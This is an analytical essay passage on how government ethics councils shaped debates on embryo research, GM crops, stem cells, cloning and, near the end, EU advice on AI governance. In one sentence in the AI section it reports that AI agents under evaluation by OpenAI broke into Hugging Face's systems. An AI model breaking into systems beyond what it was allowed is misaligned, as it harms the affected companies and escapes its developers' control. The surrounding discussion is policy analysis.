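The first is embryo research. Each renewal of the EU's multi-year research programmes raised the question of whether to fund studies that destroy embryos. In 1998 the European Parliament called for a funding ban. The Commission asked its ethics group to review the demand, and the group advised against a ban, as BioWorld reported. The group issued another opinion in 2000. According to Littoz-Monnet (2020), in *Researching Embryonic Stem Cells*, the group moved the discussion away from a yes-or-no choice by presenting intermediate positions, and the Commission could then cite the experts in support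 of its own position.

The Graduate Institute's *Governing through Expertise* (2020) argues that officials did not simply dictate the advice. Officials and experts met often and came to see the issue in similar ways. Experts also held back conclusions that would have been of no use in the policy debate, a habit the book calls "calibration". But when the rules came up for renewal again, officials controlled the question closely.

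The public record supports this last point. In February 2007 the research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, told the group that its 2000 opinion had "permitted the Commission to implement the funding" in a way that most scientists and governments accepted. He asked the group how to improve the procedure, according to CORDIS's *Potocnik calls for improvements to ethical procedure for stem cell research*. Nobody was still asking whether to fund the research. The group's reply addressed matters such as pressure on embryo donors and the use of alternatives where they exist.

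Some details fit this criticism less well. The EU still refused to fund reproductive cloning, heritable genetic changes and the creation of embryos for research, so opponents did not lose on every point. CORDIS's *Ethics group adopts opinion on human embryonic stem cell use* records that the group also wrote that the ethical conflicts had not been resolved "either academically or politically", and asked for money to encourage public debate. Experts who wanted to present a political choice as objective knowledge are unlikely to have written that.

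The second case has better evidence of intention, because Littoz-Monnet, in *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance*, quotes the officials involved. In the 1990s campaigners turned Europeans against genetically modified food, and several governments blocked it. Officials in the Commission's research department saw this as a failure of communication. One of them recalled being hired "to prevent another GM story" when the department began to promote nanotechnology. The department wanted to regulate the new materials under existing law. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society concluded that regulators should treat nanoparticles as new substances, and Friends of the Earth later called for a halt to sales until safety research was complete.

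The Commission's president then asked the EGE for an opinion on nanomedicine. The group's 2007 report treated toxicity as a technical problem that regulators could handle with better tests under existing rules. For questions such as consent and human enhancement, it recommended that the Commission fund a network of ethicists. The group met in private and had no members from campaign organisations. One of the Commission's advisers told Littoz-Monnet that officials had "jumped the gun" to take up public concerns first. She concludes that officials defused a moderate opposition by claiming to have consulted widely while working mainly with experts and industry. Officials have since sought ethics advice on gene editing and AI.

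The interviews show what the officials wanted but are weaker evidence that the plan worked, because people like to think that their strategy succeeded. A campaign by a few organisations might have faded anyway. Some of the campaign's demands survived in a 2009 EU law that made cosmetics companies mark nanomaterials in their lists of ingredients. One official said that the ethics group became involved before any opposition arose, but by Littoz-Monnet's own account the protests had begun by 2003.

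Littoz-Monnet's theory can be tested. In an article that Preston summarises, she predicts that officials will not call on ethics experts when there is no public controversy. Könninger's Austrian case, where there was advice but no significant conflict, seems to count against this. The theory could be defended by saying that officials feared a future conflict, but that can be said in nearly every case, so the prediction would then rule out very little.

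She proposes giving a real part in decisions to the people a technology affects most, including patients, consumers, factory workers and the engineers who make the products.

### Disability, and the case for using ethics experts well

In *Bioethics De-Mystified*, the philosopher Shelley Tremain argues that bioethics as a whole emerged as a technology of government, in Foucault's sense, to deal with the problem that disability poses for neoliberal societies. She sees disability as something societies produce and then set out to manage, not simply as a fact about bodies.

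A council discussing a prenatal test for Down's syndrome may reasonably ask whether women receive accurate information and choose freely. But if it never asks why people regard a child with Down's syndrome as an outcome to avoid, its report, however thoughtful, could help make the test routine. That would benefit anyone who expects to save money on care and support, even if no council member had thought about money.

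Tremain's claim is hard to accept without qualification as an account of why bioethics began. One of the scandals that helped to create American bioethics took place at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, where researchers deliberately infected some of them with hepatitis. Bioethicists were partly trying to protect disabled people from science. The field could still have come to do what Tremain describes, and her claim is more plausible as an account of what bioethicists do now.

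Nathan Emmerich, who studies bioethics as a social practice, also worries about experts but doesn't want to do without them. Warnock denies that there are moral experts, but Emmerich points out that governments treat ethicists as experts anyway. If ethicists deny that they are experts, nobody can control their influence properly, and others may mistake them for ordinary members of the public.

Emmerich argues that ethicists are experts in a particular way of reasoning, which has its own values. In a familiar exercise, students must choose between saving their spouse and saving a stranger who alone knows how to cure cancer. Academic ethicists tend to set the marriage aside, whereas most people would think it mattered a great deal, and neither way of thinking is neutral. Ethicists also hope to find the right answer by rigorous criticism, but a democracy has to accommodate people who will go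 on disagreeing. Emmerich therefore wants ethicists to adjust how they use their expertise when they move from academic debate to advising a government.

This advice is sensible, but it relies on experts to restrain themselves. The calibration Littoz-Monnet describes is also a kind of adjustment, made to suit officials. An outsider might struggle to tell whether an adviser has softened a conclusion out of respect for democracy or to please the commissioner.

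### Telling the accounts apart

| Critic | Is the effect intended? | Who gains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | Scientists meant to avoid regulation, and thinner debate followed | Scientists, and bioethicists who gain a profession | Public debate about ends |
| Tallacchini | Yes, to help industry and make the EU look like a community of values | EU institutions and biotechnology companies | Citizens' participation and constitutional reform |
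| Littoz-Monnet | Yes, officials plan it | Officials with a policy to promote, and their allies in industry | Participation by those most affected |
| Tremain | It need not be | Those who want to manage disability cheaply | Question why disability counts as a problem |
| Braun and colleagues | Partly: ministers want calm, but members need not mean to protect technology | Technological development in general | Room for political conflict, refusal and lasting limits |

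Several of these accounts could be true of different bodies, since the EGE met in private while the British bodies held many consultations. But the critics disagree about how councils control a dispute. Tallacchini and Littoz-Monnet think councils do it by keeping people out, whereas Braun and colleagues think they do it by bringing people in, together with their values and emotions. If a council opened its meetings and gave seats to patients and campaigners, Tallacchini and Littoz-Monnet would expect its advice to change, while Braun and colleagues would expect the newcomers to learn to talk like the existing members. Comparing a council's opinions before and after such a reform would help to show who is right.

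Researchers could test Littoz-Monnet's claim more directly with officials' files. Drafts of the question put to a council would show who narrowed it and why. If officials had no preferred outcome, her explanation would fail for that case, although moderate talk might still have protected the technology.

If Evans is right, the records of scientific societies should show scientists asking for an advisory body when the likely alternative was a regulator. His claim would be less plausible if scientists had often resisted commissions, or if commissions that debated ends had recommended much the same limits as those that did not. Testing Tremain's claim requires comparing how readily councils question the purpose of prenatal screening and that of, say, cosmetic enhancement.

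These criticisms assume that ethics councils have effects. Pykett and colleagues interviewed sixty ethics advisers and civil servants in Australia, Germany and Britain. They note that people sometimes say ethics committees make little difference in practice, and that nobody has tested this claim either.

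## What happened when councils advised on whether to proceed

Critics of ethics councils expect the question "should we do this at all?" to drop out of the discussion, while defenders expect it to be heard and then decided. In disputes where someone openly proposed a ban, we can see how the advisers handled the proposal and what the government did afterwards. The five disputes below are among the best known. People remember them partly for the argument about a ban, so they can't show how often a council raises the question when nobody outside is pressing it.

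### The fourteen-day limit on embryo research

Warnock's committee was free to recommend a ban on embryo research, and three of its sixteen members wanted one. The majority recommended allowing research with a fourteen-day limit, but this did not persuade many MPs at first. In February 1985, seven months after the report came out, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the time for debate. Ministers put off the decision for several years, then introduced their own bill with two versions of the crucial clause, one forbidding research and one permitting it. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to permit research.

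MPs had the committee's advice before both votes, so the advice alone can't explain the change. Scientists and patients campaigned hard between the votes, and the earlier vote took place on a Friday, when many MPs are away. But the committee did supply the terms of the law. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, researchers may keep an embryo for fourteen days or until the primitive streak (the first trace of the body's axis) appears, whichever comes first.

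The limit has lasted thirty-six years, but it restrained nobody for most of that time, so its survival is weaker evidence than it may seem against the idea that councils set only provisional limits. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, points out that scientists could not keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about seven days. They got close to fourteen only about ten years ago. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body recommending extension*, the philosopher Anna Smajdor asks whether the rule was ever a moral constraint, or just a symbol of what the public would accept. The limit has therefore had a fair test for only about ten years. It has held in law throughout, but expert support for it has weakened.

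In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own fourteen-day rule for embryo research. The HFEA recommended an extension in 2024, which prompted an eighteen-month review by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (Marsden 2026, *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research*). On 8 December 2026 the council recommended a new maximum of thirty days. Researchers could then watch the organs begin to form and see the closing of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord. The council hopes this will lead to better IVF and fewer miscarriages. Anyone who wanted to go past fourteen days would have to justify a particular limit for their project, which the HFEA would make a condition of the licence.

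The limit on culturing human embryos is still fourteen days. Parliament would have to change the Act to extend it, and it is unclear whether Parliament will, according to 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese summary of a story in *Science*.

The review included a large public dialogue, described in Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), a project page that now includes the results. Community organisations held discussions with 129 people from 21 groups, including people who rarely take part in such exercises. About 100 others, broadly reflecting the population, met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith. They considered whether to keep the limit, set a new one, or decide case by case. They were not asked to vote, but they agreed on five principles, including that there should be a fixed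 limit and that research should never reach the point where an embryo might feel pain.

None of the three options was a ban on embryo research. 许 reports that the review considered one, along with removing the legal limit, but Sciencewise helped to commission the dialogue and is the better source for what the participants discussed. Smajdor has a different complaint, that the participants were moved by the prospect of medical benefits they had heard about from scientists, who have the most to gain from an extension. She recalls that scientists once promised that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases.

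The record up to 1990 supports the councils' defenders. Committed opponents sat on the committee, though they lost, and Parliament voted on a ban. The 2026 review fits Braun and colleagues' account better, because an expert body proposed moving the limit once researchers had reached it, and the public discussed where to set it. But "provisional" understates how firm the limit is, since it has held for ten years against people who want to cross it and only Parliament can move it.

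### Embryos with human and animal material, 2007

Scientists in London and Newcastle wanted to make stem cells by removing the nucleus from the egg of a cow or other animal and replacing it with the nucleus of a human cell. They wanted to use animal eggs because human eggs were scarce. In December 2006 the government proposed to ban such work, at least temporarily. The HFEA, which had to decide on the scientists' applications, then asked the public whether it should license this kind of research in principle.

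Anyone could respond, and many of those who did were against all embryo research. The HFEA separated their answers from the rest so that it could find out where other people would set limits. Harvey and Salter describe this as excluding the opponents from consideration. That may be too strong, because a person who rejects all embryo research has already answered the question about limits, and the HFEA had no power to reopen the question of whether to allow the research at all, which Parliament had settled in 1990. But separating the answers meant that opposition to all embryo research could not affect the result.

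The HFEA also held discussion groups with expert speakers, partly to see how people's opinions changed as they learned more. It concluded that most people wanted to understand what the scientists planned and why, and tended to move from an instinctive "yuck" to acceptance. In September 2007 it agreed in principle to license the research, and it issued two licences the following January. By then, ministers had dropped the ban. In May 2008 MPs rejected an amendment to restore it by 336 to 176, and the Act they passed that year still permits the research under licence.

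Despite the consultation, hardly anyone has used the permission. The licensed scientists failed to win grants, and other researchers had meanwhile found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells.

Harvey and Salter's study of this dispute is the most detailed application of ideas like those of Braun and colleagues. They asked experts which organisations had contributed to the debate, then collected those organisations' documents from 1998 to 2011 and coded the ethical positions in them. They interpret the debate as a "moral economy", in which values compete somewhat as goods do in a market and the government tries to shape what people will want. Even if a consultation paper lists equal numbers of arguments for and against a technique, they think the argument that it could cure disease will probably outweigh several of those against it. They also discuss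 an outnumbered anti-vivisectionist, who had no part in the embryo consultation.

Harvey and Salter acknowledge that their study examines how officials thought people should be governed, and not what happened when officials tried it or whether anyone resisted. Yet they conclude that the handling of the debate "illustrates the success" of this kind of government, which their documents can't establish. They also mention other causes. Scientists had promoted the health benefits energetically, and the press supported them. Harvey and Salter also chose the case because the public was not alarmed about it, which makes it an easy case for anyone who wants to steer opinion.

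The case fits proper talk well in that opponents of all embryo research had little influence and participants came away more accepting. It does not fit on the question of refusal. Braun and colleagues would expect a government to protect the technology, but ministers had proposed a ban. Scientists, a parliamentary committee and a regulator talked them out of it, which is closer to Evans's account of scientists who resist restrictions. A defender of the councils could also be satisfied, since people heard the reasons for the research and many changed their minds.

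### GM Nation?, 2003

The British government agreed in 2002 to hold a national debate before it decided whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. One of its advisory bodies, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, had suggested the idea. The debate's steering board included an anti-GM campaigner and an industry representative. Members of the public attended nine workshops to help choose the questions, and the debate, called GM Nation?, ran for six weeks in June and July 2003.

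Anyone could take part. There were about 675 meetings, most organised locally, and people returned nearly 37,000 questionnaires. Of those who answered, 54 per cent never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and 2 per cent found them acceptable whatever the circumstances. About 93 per cent thought the technology was driven more by profit than by the public interest.

These people had chosen to come, so the figures exaggerate how hostile the country was. A survey at about the same time found roughly a third of the public opposed to GM food and one in seven in favour, with many undecided. The organisers had foreseen this problem and recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the subject to meet twice, with two weeks in between to read and talk about it. These recruits began with milder opinions than the volunteers but grew more doubtful about GM crops as they learned more, so public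 discussion evidently doesn't always make people readier to accept a technology. Four years later, the HFEA reported the opposite effect for human–animal embryos.

The steering board told ministers that people were uneasy, mistrusted both government and multinational companies, and showed little support for early commercial growing. In March 2004 ministers replied that there was no scientific case for a blanket ban and that they would decide crop by crop. They turned down beet and oilseed rape and approved one variety of maize in principle, with conditions. Three weeks later the manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize and complained that the conditions made it uneconomic. Farmers in Britain grew no GM crops commercially over the next twenty years.

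The participants therefore largely got what they wanted, but probably not because they had asked for it. Large field trials had found that the way farmers managed the GM beet and rape was worse for wildlife than conventional farming, while the GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize. These results are enough to explain all three of the government's decisions. Supermarkets had also kept GM ingredients out of their own products for years, so farmers had little reason to grow GM crops. The debate may have encouraged ministers to attach stricter conditions to the maize, but confirming this would require evidence from the government's files.

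Goven (2006) explains in *Dialogue, governance, and biotechnology* why such exercises often disappoint people. Studies in several countries had already found that the public worried about corporate power and weak regulators. Governments that were relying on biotechnology for economic growth could hardly act on those worries. If officials have already decided to ignore such worries, she argues, the dialogue risks becoming "democratic window-dressing", and people who refuse to take part for that reason may look unreasonable. The British debate did at least record these worries.

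The GM Nation? debate is evidence against Braun and colleagues' description of how councils and consultations shape the way people talk. Campaigners took part in large numbers, they asked whether to proceed, and the organisers passed on a firm answer. Harvey and Salter see the debate as a failure from the government's point of view because polarised groups dominated it, which the organisers had wanted to avoid. The result supports Irwin's more modest claim that the older system carried on underneath the new public talk.

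### Importing stem cells into Germany, 2001–02

In 2000 the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle applied for public money to work on human embryonic stem cells from abroad. Destroying an embryo for research had been a crime in Germany since 1991, but the law did not cover cells already taken from embryos in other countries. The question was whether to close this gap.

Two bodies advised Germany on whether to allow imports of human embryonic stem cells. One was a Bundestag commission of inquiry on law and ethics in medicine, with equal numbers of MPs and outside experts. The other was the new National Ethics Council, set up by Chancellor Schröder, who favoured the research. In November 2001 the commission advised against imports by a large majority. Later that month fifteen members of the council supported limited imports for a trial period, and ten wanted a moratorium or a ban. Both bodies published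 the minority's reasons. Citizens had no formal part, but they could follow a long and often fierce argument in the newspapers.

In January 2002 the Bundestag held a free vote on importing embryonic stem cells. A complete ban led in the first round but fell short of a majority, and a compromise then beat it by about 340 votes to 265. Margot von Renesse, who co-sponsored the compromise, chaired the parliamentary commission, but most of its members disagreed with her. The resulting Stem Cell Act forbids imports in principle but allows them for important research on cells that existed before 1 January 2002. The cutoff date was meant to ensure that nobody abroad would destroy an embryo to supply a German laboratory.

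German scientists soon complained that the permitted cells were old and often contaminated. In 2008 the Bundestag moved the cutoff date to 1 May 2007, and has not changed it since. Germany has banned the destruction of embryos for research within the country for more than thirty years.

This case best supports the defence. Both bodies considered refusal, one recommended it, and elected politicians wrote much of that recommendation into law. The case also resembles the arrangement Brown favours, though nobody designed it that way. Because the two bodies disagreed, no minister could claim that "the ethics experts" had settled the matter.

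The critics can also point out that Schröder set up his own council when parliament already had a commission, and that the new council gave an answer closer to what he wanted, as Littoz-Monnet's theory would predict. Researchers also got newer cells when they asked for them, though only once.

### The American vote on cloning, 2002

President Bush had instructed his council to set out competing moral positions. In July 2002 it issued its first report on human cloning, which considered using the technique to produce a child and using it to make embryos for research and then destroy them.

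The public could attend the meetings and send comments, but only the members voted. All seventeen who voted wanted to outlaw cloning to produce a child. Seven would have allowed cloning for research under regulation, and ten supported a four-year moratorium on it. Seven of those ten wanted a permanent ban but settled for a moratorium because joining the other three gave them a majority.

Congress did neither. The House of Representatives had already voted in 2001 to ban all human cloning, and it did so again in 2003, but the Senate never agreed because many senators wanted to protect cloning for research. This disagreement also blocked a law against cloning to produce a child, a practice almost nobody in Washington defended. States set their own rules. California, for example, prohibited cloning to produce a child but permitted cloning for research.

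The government council included committed opponents of the technology, a majority of its members favored stopping it, and its report discussed the question at length. This is almost the opposite of proper talk, yet the council's advice had very little effect. The moratorium would have been provisional, as the thesis predicts, but the opponents of the research proposed it for tactical reasons.

### The cases against the four marks

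| Case | Members chosen for moderation | Conclusions provisional | Nobody asks whether to proceed | Public learns to talk the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen-day limit | Mixed: opponents sat on the committee but lost | Mixed: unchanged in law, extension now proposed | Against: MPs voted on a ban | Mixed: firm principles in 2026, but no vote |
| Human–animal embryos | Fits: opponents of all embryo research set apart | Fits: proposed ban gave way | Against: the government had proposed a ban | Fits: participants grew more accepting |
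| GM Nation? | Against: campaigners took part freely | Mixed: firm public view, case-by-case policy | Mixed: people asked, ministers did not follow | Against: firm verdict passed on |
| German stem cells | Against: opponents had a majority on one body | Mixed: date moved once, the rest has held | Against: import forbidden in principle | No clear evidence |
| American cloning vote | Against: opponents had a majority | Fits: a four-year moratorium | Mixed: members advised stopping, Congress did not act | No clear evidence |

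These judgements are rough, and someone else might change several cells. The column on whether to proceed matters most, and it gives the thesis little support. People discussed refusal in all five disputes, sometimes because a council raised it and sometimes because ministers or campaigners did.

But governments rarely acted on advice to refuse. Britain forbade embryo research after the fourteenth day and Germany forbade imports of newer embryonic stem cells, but research continued within those limits in both countries. When participants in GM Nation? came close to advising outright refusal, ministers declined to follow them. When the American council unanimously advised a law against cloning to produce a child, Congress did not pass one. Braun and colleagues' claim that proper talk leaves no room for asking whether to proceed is wrong about these cases. All five fit a weaker claim, that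 asking the question seldom leads a government to give up a technology altogether. But governments would also seldom give up technologies if most of them were worth having.

### What advisers say about their influence

The best recent evidence from inside the system comes from interviews that Pykett and colleagues conducted in 2024 with 24 people in Britain, 20 in Germany and 16 in Australia. About a third of the 182 people they had listed as possible interviewees took part, ranging from a quarter in Germany to more than two-thirds in Australia. People who think their advice matters may be more willing to talk about it. The Nuffield Council, itself an adviser, was a partner in the project.

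The researchers propose judging a country's arrangements by three kinds of capacity. Operative capacity is the ability to coordinate the many bodies that give advice, from ministries to local committees. Discursive capacity is the ability to bring different kinds of expertise and public opinion into the argument. Adaptive capacity is the ability to prepare for crises and uncertain futures, which matters because officials often notice an ethical problem only after a shock. These categories are sensible for comparing countries, but they describe what a good system should be able to do and don't measure whether any advice changed a decision.

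Interviewees mostly made modest claims about how much ethics advice influenced decisions. A German civil servant said of the German Ethics Council's opinions, "We take note of it and evaluate it." A British adviser had set out the likely consequences of different choices, but said that the team of officials carrying out the policy decided everything. An Australian complained of public bodies that appoint an ethicist to rubber-stamp their work and earn a "gold ethics star". Another British adviser warned of "ethics shopping", in which officials go to the committees they already know.

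Pykett and colleagues infer that the more independent a committee is from government, the less it can change. That's plausible, but the remarks they quote do not really support it, because an adviser who is there to rubber-stamp a decision has neither independence nor influence.

In the interviews, one British adviser attributed appointments to government councils mostly to "accidental networking", though others had applied through open competitions. Even if governments don't deliberately look for moderate people, networking may favour them, since someone who quarrels with colleagues is unlikely to have a large network.

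The paper also misattributes the reflexive-government thesis, a mistake that could easily spread. It credits the main claims about governmental ethics regimes to "Braun and Kropp", but the passage Pykett and colleagues cite, on page 859, is from *Ethical Reflection Must Always be Measured*, by Braun, Herrmann, Könninger and Moore. Kathrin Braun and Cordula Kropp did write an article for the same issue of the journal, but it is on pages 771 to 782.

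Advisers who met in autumn 2025 were more hopeful about their influence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *International Roundtable (07.10.25) summary paper* records their view that advice works best when ethicists work in partnership with policymakers and publish at the right moment. They worried that officials regard bioethics as a brake on innovation, and wanted the field to be seen as enabling it. Those remarks strongly support Braun and colleagues' argument. But at least one participant said that ethicists must keep their courage and not soften their work for fear that nobody will take it up.

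### The United States without a commission

President Obama's bioethics commission closed in 2017, and neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden replaced it. The three presidents before Trump had each appointed one.

About five years later a working group convened by the leadership of the National Academy of Sciences asked Biden to revive the practice. Wolf, Charo and colleagues argued in *Recommending a New Presidential Bioethics Commission* that the pandemic, gene editing, artificial intelligence and climate change had raised questions that no existing agency had the authority to consider as a whole. They said a commission could bring in several disciplines, work in public and help people agree. They also claimed that earlier commissions had a long record of influence, citing the Belmont Report and the early 1980s commission's role in shaping the law on care for dying patients.

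These are real achievements, but they concern how to treat patients and research subjects, and a ban on medicine was never under consideration. They are therefore little evidence of whether a commission can affect the choice to develop a technology. Agencies could also be slow to act on the commission's work. In 1981 it recommended a single set of rules for all federal research on people, which agencies took ten years to adopt. In 1982 it took up compensation for people injured in research, and federal agencies had still not acted decades later.

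People who want a new commission disagree about what it should do. BioEdge's *If Trump moves on bioethics, what kind of commission should he create?* (October 2017) compares two views. Alexander Capron wanted a commission to seek consensus, because its only power is persuasion and a unanimous report is more persuasive. Rebecca Dresser, who had served on President Bush's council, thought seeking consensus could produce "a bland and anemic version of bioethics". She wanted members with a wider range of political views and people with practical knowledge of the problems. Both later joined the working group that wrote to Biden, so they evidently thought either kind of commission would be better than none.

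Dresser also recalled what Jonathan Moreno called the "Great Bioethics Compromise", in which the country watches scientific innovation closely, occasionally slows it, and leaves bioethicists to analyse how things are going. She believed that her council had annoyed people by departing from this compromise. This description closely resembles Braun and colleagues' account, although it comes from inside American bioethics and does not draw on Foucault.

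The argument against reviving the commission is that nobody has shown what the country lost by not having one. Federal agencies still regulated, Congress still voted, and the National Academies still published long reports on subjects such as heritable gene editing. The working group replied, in effect, that important questions had gone unexamined. Some had, but a commission might have examined them without changing anything.

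### Measuring influence

The share of a council's recommendations that a government adopts can be a very misleading measure of the council's influence, because ministers may have already planned some of them. Suppose a government adopts eight of a council's ten recommendations, but ministers had already planned seven of those eight. The council changed only one decision, out of the three where it asked for something new. Another council might have only four of its ten recommendations adopted, but if ministers had planned none of those four, it changed four decisions.

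A council can also raise its score by recommending only what ministers are likely to accept, as Littoz-Monnet found European advisers doing. A council that always did this would score highest, even if it had no influence. The score also leaves out cases where a council protects a technology by never mentioning some option, because there is no recommendation to count.

Interviews don't settle how much a council's advice influenced a decision. Officials have reasons to say that they decided for themselves, and advisers may overrate their reports' influence or, after a disappointment, underrate it. Interviewees may also not know what swayed them. An MP who read Warnock's report in 1984 and voted for embryo research in 1990, for example, had also heard from scientists, constituents and perhaps clergy.

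A better study would record what ministers and legislators intended before the advice arrived, using drafts, minutes and early speeches, and then see which of them changed position and what reasons they gave. The German dispute would suit this method because two bodies gave different answers to the same question within weeks of each other. Researchers could trace which members took arguments from which report in their speeches of January 2002.

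The years after the American commission closed in 2017 could provide the missing comparison with disputes that had no council. The commission closed when a president left office, not because of anything happening in embryo research or gene editing. Researchers could list the new biotechnologies that came up in the ten years before and after the closure, and note whether lawmakers seriously considered banning each one and whether they did so. They could do the same for France and Germany, whose councils continued. If the share of technologies that lawmakers seriously considered banning fell from four in ten to two in ten in all three countries, the American commission's absence probably made little difference. If the share fell only in the United States, the commission may have been keeping bans under discussion. If it rose only there, Braun and colleagues would have some of the evidence they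 lack.

The comparison would still be weak. The election that ended the commission also changed much else in Washington, and ten years may not produce enough new biotechnologies to compare. A new commission could make the comparison easier if Congress gave it a power that the commission of the early 1980s had. When that commission sent a federal agency a recommendation, the agency had to publish it within sixty days. The agency then had another 180 days to adopt the recommendation or publicly explain why it would not.

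## Public ethics advice on AI

Few of the bodies that now advise governments on AI can require anyone to respond to their advice, whereas the American commission of the early 1980s could require a federal agency to explain within eight months why it had ignored a recommendation. In most other ways, the AI bodies resemble the older ethics councils. One of them, the European Group on Ethics (EGE), is an older council that advised the European Commission on embryo research and nanomedicine. It published a joint statement on AI with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors on 16 November 2026.

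### The European statement of November 2026

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement from the two groups, argues that AI is exceptional in how fast it develops and how much of life it affects, and that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by the American non-profit DG Humana, reports that the Commission itself called a joint statement from the two groups an unusual step. The commentary lists four recommendations: the EU should keep its rules strong, match the pace of development and deployment to the danger, build its own capacity to evaluate AI models, and create a wider safety system in which people keep learning from what goes wrong.

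The advisers would let lower-risk applications move faster, but would require stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Treating irreversibility as a separate reason for caution makes sense, because the possibility of recall changed the answer most in the release-or-wait example. But serious trouble can start before deployment, and a rule that applied only to deployments would not cover it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

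Human oversight is also easier to recommend than to provide. DG Humana gives the hypothetical example of a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She is allowed to move any name on the list, but she has forty minutes to review two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and she cannot see what the ranking left out.

The advisers' most concrete recommendation is that Europe should be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies, many of them American, that develop them. The HFEA can send inspectors who understand the work into a fertility clinic, but a government that wants to know what a new AI model can do often depends on the developer for access and explanations, and sometimes for the tests.

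### Where the statement fits the four marks

It is hard to tell whether the Commission chose these advisers for their moderation. It appoints both groups, whose members are mostly senior academics, and they issued one agreed text. That would fit proper talk, but it would also fit an ordinary preference for expertise. According to the Mechanism's description of its working methods, a secretariat works with colleagues "to define exactly what is needed" at the start of each piece of advice and is also the link to policymakers in the Commission. Researchers could therefore use the secretariat's papers to test Littoz-Monnet's claim that officials narrow the question.

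Braun and colleagues thought that provisional conclusions help researchers, who can wait for a limit to be relaxed. The European advice on AI is also provisional, but it would allow rules to be tightened but not loosened. The advisers want regulation to keep evolving with the technology, and they want the EU to resist external pressure to weaken its existing legislation.

The statement fits best on the question of whether to proceed. In its abstract, the advisers set conditions for going ahead and name no kind of system that companies should not build. A year earlier, the European councils' wider network, the National Ethics Councils Forum, had used similar language in its *Statement on Ethical Responsibility towards a Value-Based European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which concerns how people build, govern and use digital systems. Its signatories insist that efficiency and market forces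 must not be the only guides.

In the November abstract, the advisers call safety and security "absolute prerequisites for AI development and deployment". Taken literally, this would forbid companies to develop any system that nobody can show to be safe. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Together, these statements are an argument for stopping the most advanced work. But the advisers recommend a "nuanced approach" to pace, so they presumably meant something weaker than "absolute".

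There is little sign of the fourth mark, teaching the public how to discuss the issues properly. The advice is for policymakers, and the Mechanism's description of its five-step process for producing it names no role for the public.

Even if the Commission did everything the advisers recommend, most of it would not count as a success for them, because the Commission had already moved in the same direction. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had called in September for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). A week later the Commission joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The advice to keep existing rules intact is the better test, because in November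 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the main duties that EU law places on high-risk AI systems, some of them by sixteen months. On this point the advisers were telling their own sponsor something unwelcome, although a year after the proposal.

The same ethics group can also broaden a question, as it did in its September 2026 statement on combining AI with data from people's brains and nervous systems. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) notes that the group looked beyond individual devices and the privacy of the data. This is closer to the wide appraisal that Stirling wanted, though such an appraisal need not include the option of refusing the technology.

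### The High-Level Expert Group and its red lines

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of fifty-two people to advise it on AI ethics. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December and the final version in April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. They were voluntary, and the group left recommendations on legislation to a separate document.

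The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, described the drafting in a newspaper article published the same month, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He and a machine-learning researcher from the online retailer Zalando had to draw up "red lines", meaning things that Europe should never do with AI. After months of consulting experts and colleagues, they proposed red lines on lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. The group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, then asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Other members, many of them from industry, insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the final guidelines use "critical concerns" instead.

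Metzinger's account comes from one unhappy participant, but the published text supports its main point, and it is about the best available evidence of proper talk in practice. The group let the question of refusal come up and assigned two members to it. Other members then asked those two, politely at first, to word their answer so that it ruled nothing out.

In June 2019 the same group called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in its recommendations on policy and investment. The Commission considered banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, according to a draft policy paper leaked in January 2020, but dropped the idea from the final version. Its bill of April 2021 would have prohibited four practices. The European Parliament and digital rights campaigners pressed for more, and the AI Act of 2024 prohibits eight, including social scoring, building facial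 recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

| What Metzinger wanted to rule out | Guidelines of April 2019 | AI Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | A "critical concern" | Banned, for companies as well as governments |
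| Lethal autonomous weapons | A "critical concern" | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| AI that people cannot understand or control | No line drawn | No ban, but extra duties for developers of the most capable models |

The early advice did not settle the question, and judging the EU by it in April 2019 would have been too pessimistic. But the law still lacks two of the three red lines in the table, the two that would have restricted armed forces and the leading developers. Banning social scoring required little change from European governments, since hardly any of them were doing it. Some of the other bans were more disruptive, because companies were already selling emotion recognition and scraped databases of faces.

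### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

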